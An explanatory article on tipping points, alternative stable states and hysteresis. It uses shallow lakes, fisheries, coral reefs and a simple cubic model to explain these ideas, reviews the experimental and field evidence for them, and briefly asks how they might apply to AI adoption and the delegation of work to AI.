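# Tipping points, alternative stable states and hysteresis in social and technological systems

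## What tipping points, alternative stable states and hysteresis are

A tipping point is a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks move it into a different condition. If the system stays there after the original pressure eases, it may show hysteresis, and ecologists call the two conditions alternative stable states. Ecologists developed these ideas by studying lakes, fisheries and grazing land. Climate scientists use them for ocean currents, and writers on technology now use the same terms for the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) and for the skills, jobs and decisions that people may hand over to it. The terms have fairly exact meanings in ecology, and a shallow lake is the easiest example to learn them from.

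Most shallow lakes probably started out clear, with plants growing on the bottom. Farm runoff and sewage add nutrients such as phosphorus, and for a long time the water hardly changes. Past a certain concentration, the water turns murky quite abruptly and most of the plants disappear. When people then reduce the nutrients to a level at which the lake used to be clear, the water stays murky. It clears only at much lower nutrient levels than those at which the plants collapsed, as Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues reported in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001).

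*Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, follows one such case, Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, through more than thirty years of data. The lake was created in 1957, averages 1.5 metres deep, and at first had meadows of stoneworts, algae that grow on the bottom much as plants do. Sewage works and farm streams added phosphorus, and the stoneworts vanished around the end of the 1960s, when the phosphorus concentration was above 0.20 milligrams per litre. In 1979 the authorities cut the yearly phosphorus inflow from more than 3 grams per square metre of lake to about 1 gram. Phosphorus and floating algae promptly fell to roughly a quarter of their peaks, but the water did not clear. The first stoneworts came back around 1990, with phosphorus below 0.10 milligrams per litre, and the whole lake became clear only in 1996.

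Each condition of the lake maintains itself. In clear water, light reaches the bottom and plants grow. The plants take up nutrients that floating algae would otherwise use, hold the sediment in place, and shelter *Daphnia*, tiny crustaceans that graze on algae, from fish. This keeps the water clear. In murky water, the plants get too little light. Without plants to shelter them, fish eat the *Daphnia* and the algae multiply. Wind stirs up the bare mud, as do bottom-feeding fish such as bream when they root through it for food. This mud was the main obstacle in Lake Veluwe after 1979, because suspended sediment blocked far more light than the algae did. Fishing crews removed bream between 1993 and 1998, and clear water spread from the shallow plant beds to the rest of the lake.

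The record is imperfect. Ibelings and colleagues had to estimate plant cover in the early and mid 1960s from counts of the water birds that eat the plants. While phosphorus changed, nitrogen also fell, a run of hard winters set back the dominant algae, and managers flushed the lake with cleaner water. Ibelings and colleagues acknowledge that field data alone cannot prove cause and effect. Still, the twofold gap between the phosphorus levels at which the plants disappeared and returned is large, and the measurements of mud and fish provide a plausible explanation for it.

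Scheffer and colleagues base their model of the lake on three assumptions: more nutrients make the water murkier, plants make it clearer, and plants die out once the water is murkier than some critical level. At an intermediate nutrient load, a lake with plants stays clear enough for them to survive, while a lake without plants stays too murky for them to establish themselves. Whether a lake with that load is clear or murky therefore depends on its past.

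### The terms

The *state variable* is the quantity that describes the system, here the clarity of the water. The *driver* is an outside condition that acts on the system and changes over time, here the inflow of nutrients. Scheffer and Carpenter, in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, require that the system does not affect the driver, or that the driver changes so slowly that the effect hardly matters. Phosphorus already in the water fits this requirement less well than phosphorus flowing in, because plants and mud exchange it with the water. In Lake Veluwe, Ibelings and colleagues argue, the mud's contribution was small. Similarly, the price of an AI tool is part of the system if it falls because many people have bought the tool.

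A *reinforcing feedback* is a loop in which a change causes more change in the same direction. For example, more plants make the water clearer, which lets more plants grow. The loop also works in reverse, because losing plants makes the water murkier, which causes further plant loss.

A *stable state* is one to which a system returns after a small disturbance. For example, dredging and record rainfall clouded Lake Veluwe in 2002, but it cleared again after the dredging ended. Even a lake in a stable state changes with the seasons and the weather, so Scheffer and Carpenter prefer the term *regime*. A *regime shift* is a large, sudden move from one regime to another. The term describes an observed change and does not imply that the system had two stable states.

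*Alternative stable states* are different states in which a system can persist under the same outside conditions. Each has a *basin of attraction*, the set of starting points from which the system moves to that state. A *tipping point* is the value of a driver, or the size of a disturbance, past which a reinforcing feedback carries the system to a different state. Scheffer and Carpenter give the example of an overloaded boat that rolls over when too many people move to one side.

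*Hysteresis* means that a system's present state depends on past conditions. It can be measured in a system with two stable states, where reversing a shift requires the driver to go back past the point at which the shift occurred, to a *threshold of return*. In some systems that threshold may be impossible to reach. Cloud forests, for example, get much of their water from mist that condenses on the trees. Scheffer and colleagues note that once people have cut the trees, the ground can be too dry for the forest to grow back.

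### Where the idea came from

Ecologists proposed the idea of alternative stable states before they had good examples of it. Schröder, Persson and De Roos trace the idea in ecology to Richard Lewontin in 1969, C. S. Holling in 1973 and Robert May in 1977. Lewontin pointed out that a community of species might have several stable compositions, so a community that recovers from a small disturbance may not recover from a large one.

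Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, looked for field evidence of this and found his best examples in the Great Lakes. Before 1930, fleets had heavily fished the sturgeon, the herring of Lake Erie and the whitefish of Lake Huron. Catches stayed high for years and then dropped suddenly, and none of the three populations showed any sign of recovering after fishing eased. Sturgeon mature late, so a slow recovery was to be expected, but the herring and whitefish were harder to explain. Worsening water quality might explain the whitefish, but not the start of the herring's decline, which came in the early 1920s, before the worst of the pollution. Holling interpreted the pattern as a move from one "domain of attraction", his term for a basin, to another. He put this cautiously, writing that it was "as if" fishing had shifted the population, and there was no untouched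 lake for comparison.

He also distinguished *stability* from *resilience*, which people still confuse. He defined stability as a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, so a system that returns faster is more stable. Resilience is its ability to absorb disturbance and keep the same relationships between its parts. The spruce budworm, a forest insect in eastern Canada, is rare for decades and then strips whole stands of fir. Its population is very unstable, but the system is resilient, since the insect, its enemies and the forest have all persisted.

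May showed how simple models of one or two species produce several equilibria, and applied them to grazing, insect pests and human parasites. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledge that the first experimental examples drew strong criticism, and that ecologists found it easier to demonstrate shifts between stable states in models than in the real world. Their review gathered newer cases from lakes, coral reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans.

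Later surveys found less support for the theory. Capon et al. (2015) reviewed 135 papers on freshwater ecosystems whose titles and keywords used the vocabulary of sudden change, a selection that should have favoured the theory. They found little evidence of alternative stable states, except in some shallow temperate lakes. Schröder and colleagues found no alternative stable states in 38% of experimentally tested systems. Shallow lakes are thus a strong example but probably not a typical one. Even among lakes, a deeper one may respond smoothly to the same nutrients.

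Scheffer and Carpenter ask whether the burden of proof should instead fall on those who assume a system has only one stable state. Someone who wrongly assumes this may go on polluting, believing the damage will be easy to undo. This is a good argument for caution where mistakes would do serious harm, but it doesn't show that any particular system has a second stable state.

### Two ways of moving between states

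Ecologists often picture the state of a system as a ball on hilly ground. The valleys are stable states, and the ball rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it is in. It can move to the next valley if something pushes it over the hill, or if the ground changes shape until its own valley disappears.

A push disturbs the state itself, as when a storm tears out a lake's plants or a pesticide kills its *Daphnia* while the inflow of nutrients stays the same. Reshaping the ground means changing the conditions, as when nutrients build up until the lake no longer has a clear state. If both valleys still exist, a push in the other direction may be enough to restore the clear state. Scheffer (2001) notes in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* that temporarily cutting the fish stock often turns a murky lake clear. If the clear valley has gone, the lake will turn murky again unless somebody lowers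 the nutrients.

In practice, slow changes in conditions and sudden shocks work together. A slow change can narrow the valley while the ball at the bottom barely moves, so the system looks healthy even as smaller and smaller pushes become enough to dislodge it. (Scheffer and colleagues call the size of the valley "resilience".) This happened to Caribbean coral reefs. Nutrients from the land favoured algae, and heavy fishing removed the fish that ate the algae, but a species of sea urchin multiplied and took over the grazing. When a hurricane wrecked the reefs in 1981, the urchins kept the algae down and coral began to recolonise. Then a disease killed most of the urchins and, with few grazers left, algae overgrew the reefs. The disease was the sudden, visible cause, but it would presumably have done much less damage to a reef full of grazing fish.

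### Five patterns that go by one name

In popular usage, "tipping point" can mean almost any rapid or persistent change. The term covers at least five different patterns, which differ greatly in whether and how they can be reversed.

*Fast growth* is the simplest case. A catchy song spreads through a school because every pupil who hums it passes it on to others. The number of hummers rises quickly, then levels off when nobody is left to catch the tune. This reinforcing feedback doesn't determine how long the song will last, and everyone may have dropped it by the next month.

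A *steep but reversible response* is a large change over a narrow range of the driver, with about the same threshold in both directions. For example, as drizzle thickens into rain, the share of people on a street with umbrellas up goes from almost none to almost all. When the rain eases, they take their umbrellas down at about the same intensity of rain.

A system with *slow recovery*, or *persistence*, has only one resting state but takes a long time to reach it. For example, a house with thick stone walls stays cold for days after a cold spell. A plot of its indoor temperature against the outdoor temperature that week would follow one path down and another back up, forming a loop that looks just like hysteresis. Scheffer and Carpenter warn that some such loop will always appear unless the system responds much faster than the driver changes. A short record can also make a temporary state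 look permanent. Lake Zwemlust, a Dutch lake that managers had cleared by changing its fish stock, stayed clear for six years before it began to turn murky again.

*Path dependence* is the broader idea that an outcome depends on the order of past events. The streets of an old town may follow tracks that farmers once walked between their fields. If the fields had been laid out differently, the streets would be different too. Path dependence does not require a threshold or a driver that somebody could reverse.

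True *hysteresis* is a kind of path dependence with more structure. A gentle press on a light switch does nothing, but a harder press snaps it on. The light stays on after the finger is removed, because "on" and "off" are both stable when no force is applied. Turning it off takes a push in the opposite direction. It won't turn off on its own, however long we wait, whereas the cold house eventually warms up.

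New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. The curve plots adoption against time during a single rise, so it cannot by itself show slow recovery, path dependence or hysteresis, though people tend to read its steep middle as a tipping point. Detecting slow recovery or hysteresis requires observing what happens after the driver returns to its earlier level, and detecting path dependence requires some evidence of what would have happened if events had come in a different order.

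Ordinary processes produce the same curve. Copying does, as with the song, and so does a falling price, even when nobody copies anyone. Suppose people differ in what a monthly subscription is worth to them, with most near the middle of the range. As the price drops steadily, a few enthusiasts sign up first, then most people, then the stragglers. If the price rises again, and using the product has not changed what it is worth to anyone, they cancel in reverse order at the same prices. This case is like the street full of umbrellas. Finding a reinforcing feedback is not enough to establish hysteresis either. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the response can range from smooth to strongly hysteretic, depending on the strength of the feedback and other factors.

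It is an open question which of the five patterns describes AI adoption, the loss of expertise, job displacement and delegation to AI. If AI tools became less useful or more expensive, people might stop using them at about the same level of usefulness or price at which they started, or they might keep using them well past it. An accountant who has relied on AI for years may recover the old skill with a few months' practice, like the house warming up, or may find that nobody is left who can teach it. Displaced workers may regain their earnings slowly, or never. A government agency that delegates decisions to AI may be able to take them back at any time, or may have lost the staff who knew how to make them.

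## How gradual change causes a jump that does not reverse

One short equation is enough to produce the shallow lake's sudden shift and late return:

dx/dt = a + kx − x³

Here x is the state variable and dx/dt is its rate of change, which is positive when x is rising and negative when x is falling. The driver, a, pushes on x from outside. The reinforcing feedback, kx, pushes x further from zero, and k sets its strength. The last term, −x³, pulls x back towards zero. This pull is very weak when x is close to zero but stronger than the other terms when x is far from it, so x cannot grow without limit in either direction. The numbers have no units, and zero is a midpoint between two conditions. For the lake, negative x could stand for clear water and positive x for murky water.

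### Raising and lowering the driver

When k = 1 and a = 0, dx/dt is zero at x = −1, x = 0 and x = 1, so the system can rest at any of these states. A state is stable if x returns to it after a small nudge. At x = 1.1, dx/dt is 1.1 − 1.331 = −0.231, so x falls back towards 1. At x = 0.1, dx/dt is 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.099, so x moves away from 0. The states at 1 and −1 are therefore stable, and the unstable state at 0 is the boundary between their basins of attraction.

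Suppose x starts at −1 and a rises from 0 slowly enough for x to settle at each step. When a reaches 0.2, the lower stable state has moved only to −0.88, but the boundary has come down from 0 to −0.21. At a = 0.3 they are at −0.79 and −0.34. At a = 0.385 they meet at x = −0.58, and just past that value both disappear. A value of the driver at which a stable state and an unstable one meet and disappear is called a *fold*. Raising a from 0 to the fold moves x by only 0.42, but any further increase, however small, moves it by 1.73, to the only remaining resting state at about x = 1.15.

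Lowering a again does not reverse the jump. The upper stable state still exists at a = 0.3 and at a = 0, so x stays there. That state disappears only at a second fold, the threshold of return, at a = −0.385, where x drops from 0.58 to −1.15.

| Driver a | x while a rises | x while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

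Between the folds, x depends on which fold a crossed last.

### How strong the feedback must be

At a fold, the push back towards the resting state has just fallen to zero, so the slope of a + kx − x³ with respect to x is zero. That gives k − 3x² = 0, or x = ±√(k/3). Substituting these values into the condition for rest, a = x³ − kx, places the folds at a = ±2(k/3)^1.5. *Bifurcations*, a chapter of physics lecture notes from the University of California, San Diego, derives the same result for a simple model of a magnet, with the external magnetic field as the driver.

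The loop narrows quickly as k falls. The folds lie at ±0.385 when k = 1 and at about ±0.048 when k = 0.25, so cutting the feedback to a quarter cuts the loop's width to an eighth. The size of the jump, √(3k), shrinks more slowly, from 1.73 to 0.87. A system with weak feedback can therefore make a conspicuous jump and still reverse it after the driver moves back only slightly. At k = 0 the loop closes, and although the response is steep around a = 0, x follows the same curve in both directions, as in the umbrella example.

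A reinforcing feedback produces hysteresis only if it is stronger than the ordinary damping on x. Any k above zero produces hysteresis, but k is better read as a net quantity, the amplification minus the damping. If amplification contributes 0.8x and damping takes away 1.0x, then k is −0.2, and the system has only one stable state despite its reinforcing feedback.

The spruce budworm, the forest insect that Holling discussed, is a more concrete case. In the model that UCSD works through, birds can eat only so many budworms. Once budworms are numerous enough, each additional one lowers the risk to the others, which is a reinforcing feedback. The same feeding behaviour can produce one stable population or two, depending on the ratio, c, between the number of budworms the forest could support without birds and the number at which the birds eat at half their maximum rate. If c is below 3√3, or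 about 5.2, there is one stable population for every growth rate. Above that, there are two at some growth rates. With c = 9, an outbreak starts when the budworms' growth rate (scaled to the birds' appetite) rises past about 0.57, and ends only when it falls below about 0.42.

The biologist René Thomas conjectured in 1981 that a system can have several resting states only if its parts form a positive circuit, a chain of effects that leads back to its start and amplifies the original change. A circuit of two harmful effects is also positive, as when murky water and plants suppress each other. Christophe Soulé proved the conjecture in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity*. However, *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) stresses that a positive circuit does not guarantee several resting states, and Kéfi, Holmgren and Scheffer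 (2016) draw the same conclusion for ecosystems in *When can positive interactions cause alternative stable states in ecosystems?*

### Tipping by driver, by noise and by speed

In the cases so far, a slowly changing driver crosses a fold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this from two other routes, neither of which needs a fold. In one, random disturbances carry the system over the boundary. In the other, conditions change too fast for the system to follow.

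In tipping by noise, random pushes move the system to another stable state while the driver, a, stays constant. With a = 0.3 and k = 1, the system rests at x = −0.79 and the boundary is at −0.34, so random pushes that add up to about 0.45 carry x across. The system then moves to 1.13 and stays there when the pushes stop. At a = 0, the boundary is further from the resting state, and crossing it would take a push of 1.

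Tipping by speed can happen when a change in conditions moves the resting states themselves faster than the system can follow. We can model this by setting a = 0 and replacing x in the equation by x − λ, where λ is a new driver. The stable states now lie at λ − 1 and λ + 1, with the boundary at λ. In the ball picture, raising λ slides the two valleys and the hill between them to the right without changing their shape, and a ball in the right-hand valley lags behind. If the ground moves at a speed of 0.3, the ball trails the bottom of its valley by 0.21 and catches up once the movement stops. If the ground keeps moving faster than 0.385, the hilltop overtakes the ball, which ends up in the left-hand valley. This critical speed equals the fold value because steady motion acts on the ball exactly as a constant push in the other direction would. If the ground moves by less than 1 in total, the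 ball stays on its own side of the hill, however sudden the movement.

Ashwin and colleagues produced all three kinds of tipping in one simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which a colder planet has more ice and so reflects more sunlight. When they dimmed the incoming sunlight by 0.04% of its initial strength per year, the warm state eventually disappeared at a fold. When they held conditions constant and added random fluctuations, the fluctuations pushed the planet out of a warm state that still existed. In the third case, they smoothly changed the settings that govern reflection from one pair of values to another, and a warm state existed throughout. The temperature recovered when the rate constant was 0.18 per year but not when it was 0.19.

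The routes can combine, and they differ in how much warning they give. As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Some researchers use this slowing as a warning sign, but tipping caused by noise or by the speed of change may occur without it. Tipping caused by speed also does not prove that a system has two stable states. Ashwin and colleagues also constructed a system that has only one stable state but fails to keep up with it when conditions change too fast. Such a system would return to that state once the change stopped, even after a large departure.

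### Why a brief overshoot may do no harm

If the driver crosses a fold and then retreats, the system may never complete the jump, because x at first moves so slowly that the driver can come back before x gets far. At a = 0.39, for example, dx/dt is only 0.005 where the stable state has just disappeared, and x needs about thirty units of time to get through. By comparison, at a = 0 a small displacement shrinks to about a seventh of its size in one unit of time.

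Whether the system tips also depends on how far the driver a falls back. Suppose x has risen to −0.40 by the time a falls below the fold. If a drops quickly to 0.30, the boundary is at −0.34, so x is still on the safe side and sinks back to −0.79. If a stops at 0.35, the boundary is at −0.43, so x has already crossed it and continues to the upper state even though a is below the fold.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived a rule for small, slow overshoots. The system avoids tipping if

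d × R × t² ≤ 16

where R is the greatest distance by which the driver exceeds the fold, t is the time it spends beyond the fold, and d describes how sensitive the system is there. To find d, one takes the system's rate of recovery from small disturbances just before the fold, squares it, and divides by the remaining distance to the fold. For the cubic with k = 1, d is about 6.9, so R × t² must stay below about 2.3. An overshoot of 0.01 is safe for about 15 units of time, and one of 0.04 for about half as long. The rule becomes too generous for larger overshoots. According to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024), the safe time then shrinks faster, at up to the rate at which quadrupling the excess quarters the time instead of halving it. Noise weakens the guarantee further, because a noisy system can tip before the driver even reaches the fold.

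A system can collapse after a small overshoot of a fold yet recover from a larger one that is reversed sooner. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues showed this in a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, with a fold set at 4°C of global warming (*Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, 2021). In one run, warming peaked 1°C above the fold and took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, and the flow collapsed from 9 to 2 million cubic metres per second. In another, warming peaked 2°C above the fold but settled within 1,150 years, and the flow recovered. In similar models of the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest, which respond faster, safe overshoots lasted only decades or years. Ritchie and colleagues took the thresholds from earlier estimates and kept the models simple, so these figures illustrate the role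 of time and are not forecasts. They note that the fastest reversals may be beyond available technology.

A fast change can tip a system that would have adjusted to a slow one, while reversing a change quickly can prevent tipping. Approaching the threshold quickly can sometimes prevent tipping too. Soons and Grafke (2025), in *Physics of an AMOC Overshoot in a Box Model*, found that faster forcing can keep the Atlantic circulation from collapsing in their model, because the initial freshening of the North Atlantic strengthens another current that brings salt back in.

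A neighbouring system can also cause an overshoot. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026) modelled a slow system with the same cubic, using k = 3, which puts the folds at ±2, and connected it to a faster system. When the slow system tipped, it pushed on the faster one for a while. If the connection was weak, the push never reached the faster system's fold. With a stronger connection, the push passed the fold but the faster system recovered. When the connection was stronger still, the faster system tipped too.

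### When the parts differ

The equation describes a uniform system, but a forest has wet and dry places, and a profession has people of different ages, habits and abilities. Suppose a hundred patches each follow the cubic with k = 1, and each adds a different fixed amount to the driver, with the amounts spread evenly between −0.3 and +0.3. As a rises, the first patch tips at about 0.085 and the last at about 0.685. The total rises in many small jumps that together look like a smooth curve.

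A gradual overall response doesn't rule out hysteresis. As a falls again, the first patch shifts back at a = −0.085 and the last at a = −0.685. At a = 0, no patch has shifted on the way up, but every patch is still shifted on the way down. Scheffer and Carpenter describe the same result from models of varied landscapes, where a drying climate kills the forest on dry sites long before it kills the forest on moist, fertile ones. With weaker feedback, the difference between the two directions is much smaller. If k is 0.25, about 42 patches have shifted at a = 0 on the way up, compared with 58 on the way down, and ordinary measurement error could hide the difference.

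All this assumes that the patches do not affect one another. If each one pulls its neighbours towards its own state, a shifted area can spread at its edges, much as clear water spread from the plant beds of Lake Veluwe. In the cubic, if this pull is strong enough, the upper state advances when a is above zero and the lower state when a is below zero. A surviving remnant of the old state can then bring the whole area back well before a reaches −0.385. Interaction can also create stable states that no single patch has. In dry country, clumps of plants trap water that runs off the bare ground around them, and Scheffer and Carpenter report that the resulting pattern can have alternative states as a whole even where a small plot alone does not.

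### From the equation to a real system

The two folds merge at a = 0 and k = 0, a point mathematicians call a cusp. *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) sets out the technical conditions under which any smooth system near a cusp behaves like this cubic, even if the system has many variables. The same cubic can therefore be used for lakes, magnets and insects near a cusp, despite their different details, if they meet those conditions. But the result assumes that a system has a cusp, so it can't be used to determine whether a given lake, labour market or government agency has one.

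Simple models may also make collapses look harder to reverse than they are. Baskett and van Nes note that support for hard-to-reverse collapses comes mostly from such models, and that the many different species in real food webs might dissipate the feedbacks that create alternative stable states. A cubic model with one variable cannot show this effect, because the modeller builds the feedback into the equation.

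Applying the equation, or the versions of it that researchers have written for reliance on AI, to a real system requires identifying a state variable and a driver that the system does not itself control. It also requires estimating k, the net feedback in the middle of the range, where a system that jumps spends the least time. The system has two stable states if k is slightly above zero and only one if it is slightly below. The curves for these two cases are almost the same far from a = 0, so a good fit at both ends gives little information about the middle.

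## How to show that a system has alternative stable states

Ecologists run experiments to test whether a system has alternative stable states. *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) describes four kinds that can settle the question.

### Four experimental tests

In a *test for discontinuity*, the experimenter raises the driver until the system shifts, then lowers it until the system shifts back. If the two thresholds differ, the system shows hysteresis rather than just a steep response. The system needs time to settle at each step, because a delayed response could look like hysteresis. The driver also has to go clearly past the fold, because the system changes extremely slowly near it. Setting up several tanks, each with its own fixed nutrient level, can't replace this test, because the nutrient level is never raised and then lowered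 within one tank. The procedure takes so long that Schröder and colleagues found only one conclusive example, an experiment on baker's yeast.

In a *test for non-recovery*, researchers disturb the system's state without changing the driver, for instance by removing a predator or clearing a patch of plants. If the system does not return to its earlier state after the disturbance ends, outside conditions alone do not determine its state. In Arctic salt marshes that geese had grazed bare, the plants did not recover when researchers kept the geese out, probably because the plants maintain the soil conditions they need.

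A slow recovery can look like a failure to recover if the experiment ends too soon. When ecologists removed starfish from rocky shores, some mussels grew too big for starfish to eat. These mussels survive after the starfish return, but nothing replaces them when they die because the starfish still eat the young mussels. Until then, their survival can look like a second stable state.

In a *test for divergence*, the experimenter gives several copies of a system the same conditions but different starting points. If the copies settle in different states, a difference in conditions can't be the reason. For example, when researchers grew floating and submerged water plants together, the winner depended on the starting proportions. If the copies all settle in the same state, the result is less informative, because the system may still have two stable states under other conditions. In a pond experiment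 by the ecologist Jonathan Chase, the starting ratio of predators to prey affected the outcome only when the ponds were moderately productive.

In a *test for random divergence*, researchers start several copies of a system from the same point and treat them identically. If the copies end up in different states by chance alone, a hidden change in the driver or a one-off accident is unlikely to be the explanation. Chaotic populations also diverge, but each follows a different path, whereas copies of a system with alternative stable states fall into a few consistent groups. The test reveals little about the mechanism.

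Schröder and colleagues also apply two criteria that the ecologists Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa set in 1983. The states must occur under the same external conditions, and each must last until all the original individuals have died and been replaced. Connell and Sousa checked the examples that theorists had cited up to then and rejected them all. According to Capon and colleagues, either the physical environments differed, the second state lasted only while people maintained it, or the evidence was inadequate.

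The requirement of equal conditions is harder to apply when organisms change their surroundings. Clear and murky lakes differ in how much light reaches the bottom, but the plants and algae cause much of that difference, so it is part of the system. In such cases, Schröder and colleagues ask for additional experiments to separate cause from consequence.

### What the experiments found

Schröder and colleagues searched the literature up to 2004 and found 35 experiments that used one of the four tests. They judged 14 of the experiments inadequate, mostly for being too short. Thirteen of the other 21 demonstrated alternative stable states, and eight showed that the system had none.

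| Test | Two or more stable states | One stable state | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-recovery | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Divergence | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Random divergence | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the 12 valid laboratory experiments were positive (83%), compared with three of the nine valid field experiments (33%). If laboratory and field systems were equally likely to have alternative stable states, a gap this large would occur by chance only about one time in 30.

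Laboratory conditions may themselves make positive results more likely, because experimenters often assemble species that do not live together in nature and keep out the weather and other disturbances that might stop a second state from lasting. But they also work mostly with small, short-lived organisms, because a microbe population can turn over within days, while a forest may need centuries. Single-celled organisms, plankton and insects account for ten of the 13 positive results and only two of the eight negative ones. All but two of the 21 valid experiments were either laboratory work on these organisms or field work on plants and larger animals, so the review can't separate the effect of the laboratory setting from the effect of the organism.

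Schröder and colleagues see no reason why a long lifespan should in itself prevent alternative stable states. Still, the evidence is thinnest for systems that, like societies, are large and slow. The review includes only two experiments on whole ecosystems, both shallow lakes. One gave a negative result and the other was an inadequate test. These percentages don't estimate how common alternative stable states are in nature, because researchers presumably chose systems in which they hoped to find them.

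### A loop without a second state

None of those experiments varied the strength of the feedback. Garnier, Hulot and Petchey (2020) varied it in 30 glass jars, in *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis*. Each jar held two species of bacteria, two single-celled species that eat bacteria, and a predator that eats those. All of them use up oxygen, and the oxygen level in turn affects them. Air replaces the lost oxygen in an open jar, so the feedback is weaker than in a closed one. The team set five levels of air exchange, with six jars at each. They warmed all the jars from 15 to 25°C over 30 days, held them there for a week, and cooled them back to 15°C over another 30 days.

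Garnier and colleagues measured hysteresis as the average difference between a jar's readings at the same temperature during warming and cooling. For total biomass, this difference was greater where the feedback was stronger, though only just significantly (p = 0.048). The trend for oxygen was similar but not significant. No jar jumped from one state to another, and they found no evidence that stronger feedback produced more states.

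They call the hysteresis "apparent", because the jars had probably not had time to settle. In simulations, a system with only one stable state produced a loop when the driver rose and fell within 200 time steps, but not when this took 20,000. As a rough example, suppose a system covers about 63% of the remaining distance to its single resting state each year. If the driver rises steadily for ten years and then falls for ten, the system lags about a year behind in both directions, so its readings halfway up and halfway down differ by a fifth of the driver's range. If the rise and fall each take a hundred years, the difference shrinks to a fiftieth. With two stable states, the gap would remain however slowly the driver moved. Repeating a test more slowly is therefore a good way to distinguish persistence from hysteresis.

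A clearer positive case is a 2012 yeast experiment by Dai and co-workers, cited by Garnier and colleagues. The yeast grows better at higher densities, which is a reinforcing feedback, and its populations had alternative stable states and real hysteresis.

### Why jumps, double peaks and good fits are only hints

Researchers cannot run such experiments on an ocean, so most claims about large systems are based on observation. Scheffer and Carpenter accept that field data can provide hints of alternative stable states, but they also want evidence from experiments and models.

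A jump in a time series might come from a jump in the driver, a steep but reversible response, or a slow cycle. The northern Pacific was often cited as a case of regime shifts until researchers looked at longer records. Schröder and colleagues note that the shifts appear in those records as parts of a regular cycle. A system can also linger near a state that no longer exists, which the glossary in *Microbiome assembly statistics toward ecosystem-scale insights, forecasting, and management* calls a "ghost attractor". The cubic equation does this just past its fold.

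Two-peaked distributions are also ambiguous. In tropical regions with intermediate rainfall, satellite data show many places with dense forest and many with open savanna, but few in between. Fire could maintain both states, because it keeps savannas open, while closed forest suppresses the grass that carries the flames. But Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) report in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* that critics think differences between the sites may explain the pattern. For example, if tree cover changed sharply over a narrow range of soil quality, there would also be two peaks, because few sites would fall within that range.

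Comparing many places at one moment is a substitute for following one place over a long time. According to Paige and colleagues, it works only if the places share the same general conditions and each has had time to approach its stable state. Coral reefs often don't meet the second requirement. A well-known model gives them two stable states, one dominated by coral and one by seaweed, depending on how much the fish graze. Critics objected that reefs around the world had not tipped into the seaweed state as proposed. The modellers conceded that proof is hard to get from a system that changes slowly and is often disturbed.

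A good model fit is weak evidence if the data cover only one direction of change. *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis* fits a curve with two thresholds to the abundance of couch grass, measured while researchers added nitrogen and after they stopped. The paper describes predicting the return path from only the first half of such data as a significant challenge. An experiment that demonstrates a reinforcing feedback does not establish alternative stable states if it examines only one part of the system, because damping elsewhere may outweigh the feedback.

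*Detecting alternative attractors in ecosystem dynamics*, by Saterberg and McCann, describes a newer method that tests whether observations from one period can predict the dynamics of another. If the system has moved to a different basin between the periods, predictions from one to the other should be worse than predictions within either. The method worked on simulated data and on a laboratory population of plankton, provided that the fluctuations came from within the system. An outside change could presumably also make the predictions worse, even if the system stayed in the same basin.

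*Consistent determination of stability regimes in natural ecological communities* (2026) applies another method to records of species' abundance. The records range from two months of one woman's gut bacteria to nearly 50 years of desert rodents, though the shorter record may cover more generations because bacteria have much shorter lives. In *Inferring alternative ecosystem states with field survey data*, Chen, Dong and colleagues offer a procedure for surveys that visit each site only once. It covers the steps from choosing sites and state variables to identifying drivers and mechanisms, but they still call controlled experiments the "gold standard".

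### Three searches that mostly came up empty

Capon and colleagues reviewed 135 freshwater papers and shortlisted 50 that claimed evidence of an abrupt shift. After they excluded experiments that were too short and comparisons between places, 27 remained. Of these, 19 claimed that an outside pressure had caused a non-linear change, and ten described possible hysteresis. Only five of the 19 followed the ecosystem after the pressure had eased, which is when hysteresis would become visible.

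Even several years of monitoring can be too short to show whether a change will last. At Lake Major in Hungary, managers removed much of the fish stock in 1999–2000, and by 2005–2006 the water was clear and full of plants, but in 2007 it was murky again. Capon and colleagues also point out that the loss and the return of plants may depend on different conditions. Murky water can kill the plants, while artificially steady water levels stop new ones from germinating, since many species need the water to drop first. After nutrient levels fell, such a lake would stay bare because of the steady water levels, a second driver, and not because of hysteresis.

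In 2020 another team of ecologists looked for thresholds, with or without a return path. They combined 36 meta-analyses containing 4,601 measured responses to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and changes in land use. In 23 of the 36, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. Only three showed the shift in the spread of responses expected if ecosystems had crossed a threshold and begun to respond in a new way, and in none did the spread have two peaks. The team concluded that managers should stop expecting to find thresholds that define safe levels of pressure.

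Their own simulations show a weakness in the method, because moderate noise was enough to hide thresholds they had built into artificial data. Critics replied that pooling many ecosystems also blurs thresholds that lie in different places, as with the hundred patches in the previous section. *Special feature*, an overview of research on long-term records, responds to the 2020 analysis with several sediment records of ecosystems that reorganised after outside changes. Capon and colleagues had excluded such records because the pressures and mechanisms in them are too poorly dated. Sediments are better evidence that a shift happened than of what caused it or whether it could be reversed.

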